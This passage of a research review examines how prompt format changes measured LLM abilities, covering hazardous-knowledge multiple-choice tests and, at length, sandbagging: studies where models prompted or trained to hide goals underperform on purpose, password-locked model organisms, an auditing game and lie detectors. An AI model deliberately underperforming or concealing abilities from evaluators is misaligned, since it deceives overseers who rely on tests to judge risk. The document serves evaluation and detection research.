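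Users reported both more refusals and worse guesses, so refusal and caution don't seem to be the whole explanation. However, a guess extracted through four rounds of argument may not be the model's best, and the argument changes the prompt. The model might also name the wrong person on purpose, which calls for different tests. The number of attempts also matters. A model that succeeds 40% of the time, as Opus 4.7 did with Järviniemi's messages, will fail five times in a row about 8% of the time. If many people run five trials each, some will see the model fail every time by chance, and they are more likely to post about it than people who notice no change.

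*Truesight* proposes a better test but has no results from it yet. The tester would list possible authors and either have the model pick one or compare the probabilities it gives their names, so that a refusal isn't mistaken for ignorance. The tester would use separate sets of texts from public writers and from recruited volunteers whose work has never been online. The tester would also mask names and places, and have another model paraphrase the texts. If accuracy stays high after masking but drops sharply after paraphrasing, the model was probably relying on style.

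Another check is to compare a base model with its tuned version. One user suggested giving DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base model a blog post followed by "Posted by", then asking the tuned version who wrote the same post. In an earlier informal trial, someone pasted in a post by Dynomight, the blogger who ran the chess tests, and added "Author:". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B answered "dynomiiiiiiiiiight", apparently a spelling from an old subscription form on the blog. The user thought that base models were much better at this than chat models. This is only an anecdote, but the spelling suggests that the model was completing a partly memorized web page, which it would be less likely to do in reply to a chat question.

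### Comparing probabilities instead of asking

Researchers can also test for authorship without asking the model anything about authors. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, measure how much one text helps a base model predict the style of another. To check whether the same person wrote texts *t*₁ and *t*₂, they proceed as follows:

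1. An instruction-tuned model rewrites both texts in the driest, plainest style it can. Call the plain versions N(*t*₁) and N(*t*₂).
2. A base model receives N(*t*₁), then the original *t*₁ as a worked example of restoring the style, then N(*t*₂).
3. The researchers measure the average log probability that the base model gives to the tokens of the original *t*₂:

$$S(t_2 \mid t_1) = \frac{1}{n}\log P\big(t_2 \mid N(t_1),\, t_1,\, N(t_2)\big)$$

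4. They subtract the highest score that *t*₂ gets when any of ten unrelated "anchor" texts replaces *t*₁ as the example.
5. They repeat the procedure with the two texts swapped and average the results. If the average exceeds a cut-off, they conclude that one person wrote both.

The plain version gives the model the content, so the model mostly has to predict the style. The anchors are necessary because some texts are harder to predict than others, whoever wrote them. Suppose a suspect wrote an eccentric letter that scores −3.0 with the suspect's text as the example and −3.2 with the best anchor. A bland letter by someone else scores −2.0 with the suspect's text and −1.9 with the best anchor. The bland letter has the higher raw score, but subtracting the anchor scores gives +0.2 for the eccentric letter and −0.1 for the bland one.

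With a base model of 24 billion parameters, this likelihood method had an average F1 score of 74.9% on 11 sets of fan fiction and online posts. A version without anchors scored 70.3%. Two methods that put the question directly to a model of the same size scored 57.3% and 30.1%.

Part of the gap may come from how the cut-off between yes and no was set for each method. Miralles-González and colleagues chose their cut-off using 2,000 labelled examples, but the direct questions had no cut-off tuned this way. On one set, the weaker of the two question methods scored 33.33%. A method that always gives the same answer on a balanced set would get that score if F1 is averaged over both answers. So the model may have had some sense of who wrote what but almost always answered the same way. A fairer comparison would measure the probability of "yes" after the direct question and choose a cut-off for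 that too.

When the researchers left out the plain versions and had the base model continue from one text to the next, the input was more natural, but accuracy dropped sharply on pairs with unrelated topics, because an abrupt change of subject is hard to predict whoever is writing. The method also needs a sample of the suspect's writing, whereas Claude named Piper from what it had learned in training, so neither result shows how well a model would do at the other task.

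### What multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge measure

Many researchers test for weapons-related knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are mostly harmless in themselves, but they cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) scores each question by the probabilities the model gives the option letters, so it gets an answer even when the model's most likely reply is a refusal.

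A model can score well above chance on these questions without the knowledge they are meant to test. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. They also gave three models the options without the questions, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly. If their successes had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 180, so the models must have relied on many of the same clues.

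The cybersecurity questions have a similar weakness. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) found that the correct option was the longest in 52% of the 21 questions where a model's accuracy rose after researchers attacked its unlearning, but in only one of the other seven. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some apparent recovery of dangerous knowledge is really better guessing.

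A model that answers correctly without seeing the question can still be using real knowledge. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that reasoning models sometimes work out what the missing question must have been and then solve it. Longer lists of options make guessing harder. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026), scores that were near-perfect with a few options often fell with 100, mainly because more of the wrong options were easy to confuse with the right one.

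O'Brien and colleagues wanted to know whether removing biological-threat documents from the pretraining data prevents a model from learning about those threats. They needed a sounder measure, so they made two new versions of the biology test. The first keeps the lettered format but drops the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly from the options alone. The second is a cloze test with length normalisation, and it leaves out 197 questions that depend on the list of options.

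| Model | Letters, all questions | Letters, harder to guess | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 64.6% | 46.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B, base | 67.3% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B, tuned | 66.4% | 56.5% | 45.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 61.0% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B, tuned | 63.9% | 53.7% | 38.1% |
| O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% |

Models trained on filtered data scored about 40% on the full lettered test, which could look like substantial remaining knowledge, but they scored no better than chance on the cloze test. An attack on the filtered models' internal states also raised their lettered scores surprisingly well but did not work on the cloze test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack taught general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. To check whether the filtered models were merely unused to the lettered format,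 they also trained them on almost 100,000 other multiple-choice documents. The filtered models' scores on the questions that are harder to guess rose by only about two points, and the unfiltered model gained just as much.

The cloze test can in turn understate knowledge, as when "puddle" beats "whirlpool bath". The two tests used different sets of questions, but that can't explain the whole drop in the table. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct got about 922 of the 1,273 lettered questions right. Even if those included all 197 questions that the cloze test leaves out, it still got at least 725 of the other 1,076 right, or 67%. Its cloze score on the same 1,076 questions was 46%, so the format gap is at least 21 points. Some of that gap comes from guessing based on clues in the options and some from knowledge that the cloze test fails to bring out, but we can't tell from these results how much comes from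 each.

Lettered tests can also score a model too low for reasons other than weak binding. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that two models sometimes gave badly formatted answers to multiple-choice questions. The testers treated this as a fault of the format and used another language model to extract the intended answers before scoring.

Some developers now rely less on single-answer questions. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes OpenAI biology tests that include open questions about laboratory protocols, expert-level questions graded against a rubric, and virology problems with several correct options. Allowing several correct options makes a lucky guess much less likely. With five options and at least one correct, there are 31 possible answers, so a random guess is right about 3% of the time. But a model can fail such a question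 by missing just one of three correct options, which makes a low score harder to interpret.

### One model on both sides of a threshold

Suppose a developer decides that any model with a score of at least 60% on the WMDP biology questions needs extra safeguards. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct would need them according to either lettered test, with 72% and 65%, but not according to the cloze test, with 46%. Luck can't explain the difference, because the 95% margin of error on the cloze score is only about three points. In general, if a model scores *s*, a better format would add *g* points and the threshold is *T*, the test wrongly clears the model whenever

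$$s < T \le s + g$$

A format gap therefore matters most for models that score just below the threshold, because a few points can change the decision. It can also cause a false alarm if the extra points come from clues in the answer options.

Which side is right in Llama's case depends on why the developer chose 60%. If the reason is that biologists score about 60% on the lettered test, the cloze score can't be compared with that figure, because the biologists saw the options and nobody knows what they would score without them. The same score can also mean different things in the two formats. A model could score 46% with letters by always picking the longest option. On the cloze test, the filtered models' results suggest that a model without the knowledge would score about 25%, so 46% is evidence of knowledge.

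Developers seldom rely on a single test to decide whether a model is dangerous. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) still scores the 408 chemistry questions in WMDP by likelihood, with no examples in the prompt, but it describes the result as a measure of knowledge rather than of the ability to make weapons. Its assessment of biological risk also draws on tests of agents, tests of refusals and a trial of how much the model helps people. If one test misses an ability because of its format, the error is less dangerous when the other evidence doesn't depend on the same format.

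No published study appears to give one model the same biology or cybersecurity tasks both as chat requests and as documents to continue. *Deep Ignorance* comes closest, but both of its formats are plain question-and-answer prompts, and they differ mainly in whether the model sees the options. A researcher could, for instance, give a model a hacking exercise as a request, then as a published solution that breaks off before the decisive step, and score both attempts with the same program. Until someone does this, we can only guess at the size of the gap for such tasks. It could be large, as it is for chess and factual recall, but it could also favour the question, as it does for grammar in large models.

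### Should testers use base models?

One proposed safeguard is to test the base model for dangerous abilities as well as the tuned one. In an online debate about Google DeepMind's practice of testing only models that had been through reinforcement learning, its proposer worried that this training can stop a model from showing an ability without removing it. He imagined a chess program whose trainers reward it for putting up a good fight but punish it for winning. The program would learn not to win, but it would have to play well to lose narrowly, so the training could improve its chess while hiding its skill. Another participant added that skills from pretraining should show most clearly in the format the model learned them in, such as game records for chess.

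Critics replied that developers want their models to be good at programming and long tasks, so later training improves these abilities rather than hiding them. Base models are also clumsy at open-ended work. METR had found that GPT-4's base model did poorly as an agent, even though, as one critic recalled, the prompt contained perhaps ten examples. The critics agreed that tuned models may refuse or make little effort on tasks that look harmful, such as bioweapons tasks. For these, they suggested testing a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to follow instructions but not trained to refuse. The proposal's author agreed that such a model would probably score higher than the base model, though he was uneasy about anyone making one.

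The critics are probably right about agent tasks. Testers learn very little about what a determined user could achieve from a base model that starts writing an imaginary forum thread after ten steps. Using a helpful-only model also avoids refusals, which are the most obvious reason a tuned model would score too low on a dangerous task.

But a helpful-only model doesn't give an upper limit for every ability. If instruction tuning makes rare facts harder to recall, as it did for lake areas in Gemma 3 27B, leaving out the training to refuse won't reverse that. The same may be true of recognising authors. On the WMDP biology questions, the base and tuned versions of OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 3 4B scored within three points of each other in every column of the table. These are small models and the questions give strong cues, so the comparison doesn't rule out a larger loss on open-ended questions. Running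 the base model too on tests of recall takes little effort and could reveal such a loss, but for long tasks it is better to put that effort into testing the helpful-only model.

### What published studies leave out

Readers can allow for these problems only if a study explains how it tested its models, and most studies explain very little. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit first posted in May, examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. It uses the term "publication elicitation gap" for the difference between the systems a paper tested and the systems a reasonable reader would take it to describe. For example, a paper might test a small, cheap model with one bare question and no tools, then conclude that "AI" cannot make a diagnosis.

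In the audit, only 21.2% of full papers on models that can reason before answering stated whether reasoning was on. Only 18.4% of full papers gave the test date. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested.

Gringras and Salahshoor also measured how far the tested models were behind the best public model of the time on Epoch AI's capability index. The median gap was 10.45 points, compared with 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. However, they had to estimate the test date for most papers. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. This may be because those papers were more careful, but the true gap across all papers could also be much smaller than 10.45 points.

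Small weaknesses in a test can add up. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine choices, such as the prompt, the tools and the reasoning mode, each preserved 90% of a model's performance, only 39% would remain. They acknowledge that treating the losses as independent is a simplification, since a better prompt can make up for a missing tool. They did not rerun the tests, so the audit can't show how many reported failures would become successes with a current model and a better prompt.

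## Can a change of wording expose a model that underperforms on purpose?

A low score can also come from a model that has an ability but holds it back. Researchers call this sandbagging, whether the model does it strategically or a developer trained it to look weak. It is hard to detect because a deliberate wrong answer looks much the same as a real mistake. Changing the wording could help expose it if the model underperforms only when it recognises a test. For example, a multiple-choice question about a toxin is obviously an exam item, but an unfinished encyclopedia paragraph that needs the same fact to complete it is not. If the model does much better with the paragraph, sandbagging is one possible reason.

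No published study appears to have tested this hypothesis directly. Existing evidence covers parts of it, including whether a model's score changes when it sees signs that it is being tested, and whether new prompts expose models already known to have hidden abilities.

### Does recognising a test lower the score?

In an ordinary model, test-like wording seems to change style more than accuracy. Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, gave gpt-oss-20b the same tasks in two wordings. The test-like version had exam-style headings and asked the model to show its work, while the everyday version casually asked for just the answer. On arithmetic and calendar problems, the test-like wording made the model's reasoning about 300 to 360 characters longer and cut the share of answer-only replies by about 40 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 2 points at the medium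 reasoning setting and by 12 points at the higher one. With 50 runs per condition, the 12-point rise is six answers and could be luck.

The other tasks gave similar results. On code repair at the higher setting, test-like wording raised use of the required layout by 26 percentage points, but only one more of 19 repairs met all the requirements. Exam headings in Urdu raised accuracy on maths problems by two answers in 24 at medium length and lowered it by three at the higher setting. The two wordings also differed in whether they asked for visible reasoning, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of recognising a test. It covers one model with no known reason to do badly, and is useful mainly for showing how scores can change without deliberate underperformance.

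A model with a reason to underperform may do so under one wording of a test but not another. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) prompted Kimi K2.6, an open-weight reasoning model, to pursue and conceal a goal, then asked it data-analysis questions. The model never underperformed when the questions came alone, but it underperformed on 43% of them when a note said that evaluators would treat a high score as a sign that it could sabotage research. After the researchers trained the model on invented documents that made the note more believable, the rate rose to 96% with the note and stayed at zero without it.

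Before the extra training, the model accepted the note in its written reasoning in about 42% of responses and underperformed in nearly all of those. It doubted the note in about half of its responses and underperformed in very few of those. Its underperformance therefore depended on whether it believed that a good score would have consequences. This complicates the hypothesis, because an item can look like an exam without giving the model any reason to fail it. Rewriting the item as a document would help only if it also removed the belief that someone will act on the answer.

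*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that prompts designed to heighten models' awareness of being tested also increased underperformance. Programming was an exception, as models wrote in their reasoning that they would underperform but then produced correct code. The effect of wording may therefore depend on the task.

In both studies, the researchers created the conditions for sandbagging. Haroen and colleagues had first searched 13 open-weight reasoning models for one that behaved well only because it suspected someone was watching, and found none that reliably did. If natural cases are this rare, an unexplained format gap in a current open model probably has a more ordinary cause than sandbagging.

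### Why a format gap alone proves nothing

Models that aren't underperforming on purpose often score very differently when a test's format changes. For example, models can have a large gap between their cloze and letter scores on HellaSwag, and there is no reason to think those models were underperforming on purpose at finishing short passages.

Refusal training is harder to tell apart from deliberate underperformance because it particularly affects hazardous questions. A chat model may decline a question about a toxin but complete a textbook sentence containing the same fact, since textbooks seldom contain refusals. Claude's refusals to name authors created a similar ambiguity. Explicit refusals are easy to count, but *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) notes that training against refusals may remove only the explicit ones and leave hidden underperformance.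 A failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge could have the same effect. In either case, the model would score too low without underperforming on purpose, and a new format might raise its score.

### The excess gain

A better test compares gains. The tester gives the suspect model hazardous and harmless items in both formats, then does the same with a reference model that is not under suspicion. If *G* is the number of points a model gains from the new format, the excess gain is

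$$E = (G_{\text{suspect, hazardous}} - G_{\text{suspect, harmless}}) - (G_{\text{reference, hazardous}} - G_{\text{reference, harmless}})$$

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Model | Gain on hazardous items | Gain on harmless items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 25 points | 5 points | 20 points |
| Reference | 6 points | 5 points | 1 point |

The excess gain is 20 − 1 = 19 points. Subtracting the gain on harmless items removes the general benefit of the new format. Subtracting the reference model's difference removes any extra gain an honest model would show on hazardous items, for instance because textbooks cover toxins more often than chats do.

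Haroen and colleagues reasoned similarly. They measured how much their training widened the gap between two conditions, instead of relying on the gap itself. As a control, they applied one of their procedures to an ordinary GPT OSS 120B model, and the gap did not widen.

An excess of 19 points could be due to chance if each score is based on only 200 items. The calculation combines eight scores, each with its own sampling error. With 200 items per score and accuracies near 50%, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the errors are independent, the excess has a standard error of 10 points and a 95% margin of error of about 20. With 1,000 items per score, the margin shrinks to about 9 points. Using the same items in both formats usually reduces it further.

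The comparison also depends on the scale used to measure gains. Suppose the suspect rises from 40% to 65% on hazardous items and from 90% to 95% on harmless ones. It could not have gained 25 points on the harmless items, because it had only 10 left to gain. In log odds, the scale that Hu and Frank used, the two gains are 1.02 and 0.75, which are much closer than 25 and 5. The best harmless items are therefore ones on which the models start with about the same scores as on the hazardous items.

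Even a reliable excess has several possible causes besides sandbagging:

- The suspect may have had more refusal training than the reference model. Scoring only the items that it tried to answer removes explicit refusals, but not vague or half-hearted answers.
- Its developer may have openly tried to remove hazardous knowledge, and the new format may recover some of it.
- The two models may have learned from different data. If the suspect read many biology papers but had little practice with biology questions, a paper-like format will suit it unusually well.
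- The new format may contain clues to the hazardous answers that only the suspect is able to use.
- The tester may have tried many formats and reported the one with the largest excess.

A small excess doesn't rule out deliberate underperformance either. The model could underperform in both formats, or on harmless items as well as hazardous ones. In the second case, the new format might raise both scores equally, and the subtraction would cancel the increase that could have revealed the underperformance.

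### Experiments with hidden abilities

To test a detection method, researchers need models whose true ability they know, so they make model organisms, which are models with a deliberately created flaw. A common kind is the password-locked model, which learns to answer well when the prompt contains a password and badly when it doesn't. Researchers can measure the model's true ability by including the password in the prompt.

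*The Elicitation Game* tested ways to recover abilities that models hide behind a password, without using the password. It compared few-shot prompts, prefilling (writing the first words of the model's reply), steering (changing the model's internal state as it runs) and fine-tuning (further training on examples). The tests used ordinary password-locked models and a more resistant kind called circuit-broken models. On multiple-choice questions about weapons-related knowledge, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds, and combining techniques helped, but steering did not work well. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken models' ability. The paper recommends fine-tuning whenever testers can do it.

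Newer results are more mixed. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) instructed four models to answer incorrectly and then tried to restore their scores. The table shows accuracy on MMLU's four-option questions. Fine-tuning here means training a small set of added parameters on four correct examples.

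| Model told to underperform | No countermeasure | Prefilling | Five examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 24.3% | 30.8% | 15.6% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.3% | 67.8% | 73.0% | 57.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.3% | 42.3% | 51.3% | 60.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.5% | 27.8% | 20.0% | 74.5% |

Five worked examples restored most of Qwen's performance but made Mistral perform worse. Perhaps the examples showed Mistral more clearly what a correct answer looks like, which also helps a model that has been told to avoid correct answers. A tester who tried only this prompt would have detected Qwen's deliberate underperformance but become less suspicious of Mistral.

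The same study tested model organisms from *The Elicitation Game*, and prompting sometimes beat fine-tuning on them. A password-locked base version of Mistral reached 57.8% with five examples and 39.2% with the same kind of fine-tuning, though the fine-tuning results varied widely between runs. For the circuit-broken base version, prefilling gave 60.8%, while five examples gave only 26.8%. Both prompts stayed below 29% on the circuit-broken instruction-tuned version, so no single change to the prompt worked on every model.

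Niyigaba and colleagues also looked for signs of sandbagging inside the network. They measured how strongly attention heads, the parts of a network that pass information between tokens, varied together within groups. This connectivity fell by 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points when the models followed instructions to underperform. Paraphrasing an honest prompt changed it by at most 0.24 points, and an instruction to refuse, tested in two models, changed it by at most 0.18. The measure is promising because rewording and refusals are what make a format gap hard to interpret. However, the researchers compared each model with itself under known instructions and used the result to recover hidden abilities. They did not try to identify sandbagging models in a mixed group.

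### Signs in the wrong answers

Wrong answers can also be evidence that a model is underperforming on purpose. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows an idea from forensic neuropsychology, which clinicians use to judge whether a patient is faking a memory problem. Someone who doesn't know the answers to a forced-choice test should score at chance, so a score far below chance suggests that the person recognises the right answers and avoids them. On 400 four-option questions, a guesser would score under 20% only about 1% of the time, so Mistral's 15.6% would look suspicious on a test of that length.

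This sign is often absent, though. When researchers told small models to underperform, the models mostly favoured certain positions in the list of options instead of avoiding the right answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B chose option E 31.8% of the time and option F 26.1%. Such a skew could be a warning sign whatever the score. But honest models that are bad at matching letters to answers also favour certain letters, so the skew, like a format gap, needs to be compared with that of a reference model.

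### An audit with the answers hidden

These experiments were all easier than a real audit because the researchers knew which models were underperforming. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging without knowing this. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tasks. To win outright, the blue team had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to every sandbagging model and at most 50% to every harmless one, with clear supporting evidence.

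Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Cedar underperformed on many tasks. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, it scored 75% without its password and 90% with it. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises. The other three models were harmless, but two behaved oddly, such as by switching languages in the middle of their reasoning. The third, Yew, was a small Llama model padded with layers that did nothing, so it looked like a large model with suspiciously poor scores.

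In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, change prompts and examine the models' internal states. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows the probability of sandbagging that the blue team assigned to each model.

| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
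| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. In the first phase, it accused all three harmless models and judged only Cedar fit for release. Taylor and colleagues call this result worse than chance, but tossing a coin for each model would get at most one right about 19% of the time. Taylor and colleagues also suspect that the team exaggerated its probabilities because of the rules for winning. The false alarms are still serious, because an auditor who accuses every harmless model gives developers no usable information.

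### Prompts that should not help an honest model

The blue team made most of its first-phase judgments by changing the prompt. It reasoned that a gain is more suspicious if the new prompt would not help an honest model, because something other than ability must then have been holding the model back. The team ranked prompts by how unlikely they were to help. Random text and instructions to do badly came first, followed by irrelevant material such as recipes, then Bible verses and encouragement to try harder. Worked examples and advice about the task were the least informative because they help honest models too.

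A gain from a change of wording need not be a sign of sandbagging. Harmless models sometimes gained as much from irrelevant prompts as the sandbagging ones did, or more, and Cedar gained less than some of the harmless models. Part of this was probably luck. The team tried 16 prompts on up to five tasks, or up to 80 comparisons per model. At the usual 5% threshold, about four of 80 comparisons would be significant by chance, and about two of those would be gains. Oak's 8-point gain on the hacking exercises rightly made the team suspicious, but it could also have been luck.

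Worked examples misled the team in another way. After Maple saw a transcript of a won tic-tac-toe game, its success rate rose from 5% to 48%, and the team took this as strong evidence of sandbagging. But the opponent always played the same move in the same situation, so Maple could win by copying the transcript. The examples also showed it how to make valid moves with the game's tools.

After the game, Taylor and colleagues compared average gains from prompts on tasks where a model was sandbagging and tasks where it wasn't, and found no significant difference. Prompts became informative only when the researchers compared each model with the original from which the red team had made it. The sandbagging models then generally showed larger gains than their originals. This supports using excess gain to detect sandbagging, but only with a very close reference model. The blue team's reference was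 the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and the effects of prompts on it poorly predicted their effects on other honest models. Outside auditors seldom have a version of the suspect that is equally capable and known to be honest.

In an easier practice game, one change of wording exposed a sandbagging model called Tarun, though the researchers noticed this only afterwards. A prompt that described the model as helpful, harmless and honest reliably raised Tarun's coding score and did not affect the original Llama's. During the game, the blue team also tried translating the instructions into Mandarin, but this had no consistent effect.

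Training on a single correct example worked better than any prompt. It raised Cedar's score above the one it got with the password. It would also have raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 points, but the team did not have time to try it there. However, it also raised the harmless Baobab's score on a set of hard science questions by 10 points. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance may be easier than proving it was deliberate.

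### Has anyone tested pretraining-like text?

None of these studies rewrote test items as documents for a sandbagging model to continue. Few-shot prompts and prefilling come closest, because they make a correct answer look like the natural continuation. The blue team's psalms are pretraining text, but they came before an ordinary test question and didn't change its format. Haroen and colleagues used documents for training, not for asking questions.

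Oak's password was a small change in the layout of the tool descriptions, which raised its score on the hacking exercises from 28% to 41%. A tester who happened to make that change would have found a real sign of sandbagging, but Sclar and colleagues found gaps that large after equally trivial changes in models that were not sandbagging. A test worded like a document would probably work poorly on Cedar. Most of its training text was ordinary educational web pages, so it probably underperformed on other text too, not just text that looks like a test.

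### Can a model's probabilities reveal a lie?

Comparing string probabilities avoids explicit refusals but may not avoid sandbagging, because training that changes a model's answers also changes the probabilities behind them. *Did you lie?* (2026), by Cooney, Africa and Irving of the AI Security Institute, gives some indirect evidence of the problem. It tested four lie detectors. One used the model's output probabilities, two used its internal activity, and in the fourth a language model judged the written reasoning. When prompts led models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters.

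The researchers then tried 13 model organisms that had learned in training to say things they didn't believe. The detectors based on probabilities and internal activity did much worse on these. The judge that read the reasoning still had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82. Part of that success comes from how the researchers selected the organisms, because they had used the written reasoning to check what each one believed.

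Even a judge that scores 0.82 would raise many false alarms if lies are rare. Suppose that 2% of a model's answers are lies and the judge is right 82% of the time on both lies and honest answers. Among 1,000 answers, it would flag about 16 lies and 176 honest answers.

Cooney and colleagues also question whether earlier model organisms, including those of Taylor and colleagues, believed the opposite of what they said. Taylor and colleagues accept that their models may have learned to underperform by reflex, without understanding that they were doing so. Such a model provides only weak evidence about the wording hypothesis, because it may not need to recognise a test in order to underperform.

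Haroen and colleagues' version of Kimi is more suitable, because its underperformance clearly depended on what it believed about the test. A researcher could present the same data-analysis problems both as questions and as half-finished reports, include the note about dangerous abilities in each, and then repeat the comparison without the hidden goal. But the goal and the note must both appear in the prompt, so even the half-finished report would not look much like an ordinary document.

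## What should a standard elicitation protocol fix, vary and report?

A tester may want to know which of two models is better at chemistry, or whether one of them knows enough chemistry to be dangerous. The tester should give both models the same prompt when comparing them, because otherwise the difference in their scores could come from the prompts. To find out whether a model is dangerous, the tester needs the prompt that works best for that model, because a determined user will look for it.

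The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, recommends always grading every model's answers by the same criteria. Under this guidance, how strictly testers standardise prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn.

Some tests of dangerous abilities are designed mainly to compare models. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the hazardous knowledge of 12 commercial models with four-option questions on chemistry and biology. They call the result an upper bound on what a model would recall unaided in an open-ended answer. That is usually reasonable, but the result isn't an upper bound for a model that handles lettered options badly, and a test with only one layout can't identify such a model.

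### Running both formats and keeping the better score

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) proposed a standard for multiple-choice tests of base models because published scores were not comparable. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, one leaderboard used cloze scoring and gave Llama 2 13B 59.4% and Llama 3 8B 60.2%, nearly a tie. Meta, which developed both models, used lettered options and reported 67.6% and 78.6%.

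OLMES fixes almost everything a tester could otherwise choose. Each task has an exact prompt and five hand-picked examples whose correct answers are balanced across the letters. Each letter in the list of options follows a space, so that "B" in the list is the same token as "B" in the answer. For cloze scoring, Gu and colleagues compared four ways of normalising on 15 base models and assigned one to each task. For example, HellaSwag normalises by the number of characters, while OpenBookQA normalises by the answer's probability after a neutral text, the remedy for "whirlpool bath". On average, the assigned method scored within about a point of the best one for each model.

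OLMES lets only the format vary. Every model is tested with both lettered options and cloze scoring, and the higher score counts. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest models scored close to chance with letters and above it with cloze, while Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with cloze. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) follows the same rule.

Under this rule, one model's score can come from letters and another's from cloze, and a reader who sees only the OLMES scores could easily overestimate how much more the first model knows. On the leaderboard, which used cloze for both, Llama 2 13B was 6.3 points ahead of Llama 2 7B. With OLMES, which takes the larger model's score from letters and the smaller model's from cloze, the lead is 13.1 points. The two tests also used different examples and normalisation, so the format may not explain the whole change.

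OLMES is a good standard for its purpose, tracking base models during training and comparing them afterwards, but it isn't designed to find the limit of what a model can do. Both of its formats use the same five examples, and neither lets the model write out its reasoning. Gu and colleagues left generated answers and chat templates to later work.

### Averaging over many prompts

Another approach is to run the test with many prompts and report the average. Suppose scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of *σ*, and the choice of questions adds a standard error of *s*. If the tester uses *F* prompts chosen at random and the same questions for each, the standard error of the average is roughly

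$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{F} + s^2}$$

If σ is 5 points and the test has 200 questions, which makes s about 3.5 points, a single prompt gives a standard error of 6.1 points. Using ten prompts reduces it to 3.8, while doubling the number of questions reduces it only to 5.6. Gu and colleagues capped most of their large tests at 1,000 questions for a similar reason, judging that variation from formatting would usually outweigh the precision gained from more questions.

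Statistical models can estimate these components from test results. In a report for the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use such models to divide up the variation in scores and estimate how hard each question is. Reporting the variation between prompts along with the average score would show readers how much the score depends on wording.

Averaging scores across prompts suits comparisons between models, especially because a good format for one model is often a poor one for another. But an average is a bad way to put an upper bound on a risk. A model that scores 80% with one prompt and 30% with nine others averages 35%, even though a user who finds the good prompt gets 80% performance. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, likewise says that tests meant to find an upper bound need to measure a model's maximal performance rather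 than its average.

The average also depends on which prompts the tester includes. Ten prompts that differ only in colons and line breaks are all the same kind of document. If the model does much better when the prompt is written as an unfinished report, the average over those ten will be precise but will understate the model's ability.

### Giving every model the same training

Models differ in how much practice they have had with a test's format. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) propose to even out this difference by training every model on the same kind of task, though not on the test questions themselves, before testing it.

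They tried this on 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided the models by whether their training came before or after November 2023, because around then developers began to report adding instructions and question-and-answer text to pretraining. They then fitted accuracy *A* to the amount of computation *C* used in pretraining:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

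Here *r* is the score from guessing, *c_e* is the point at which scores begin to rise above it, and ε is noise. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. It was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems.

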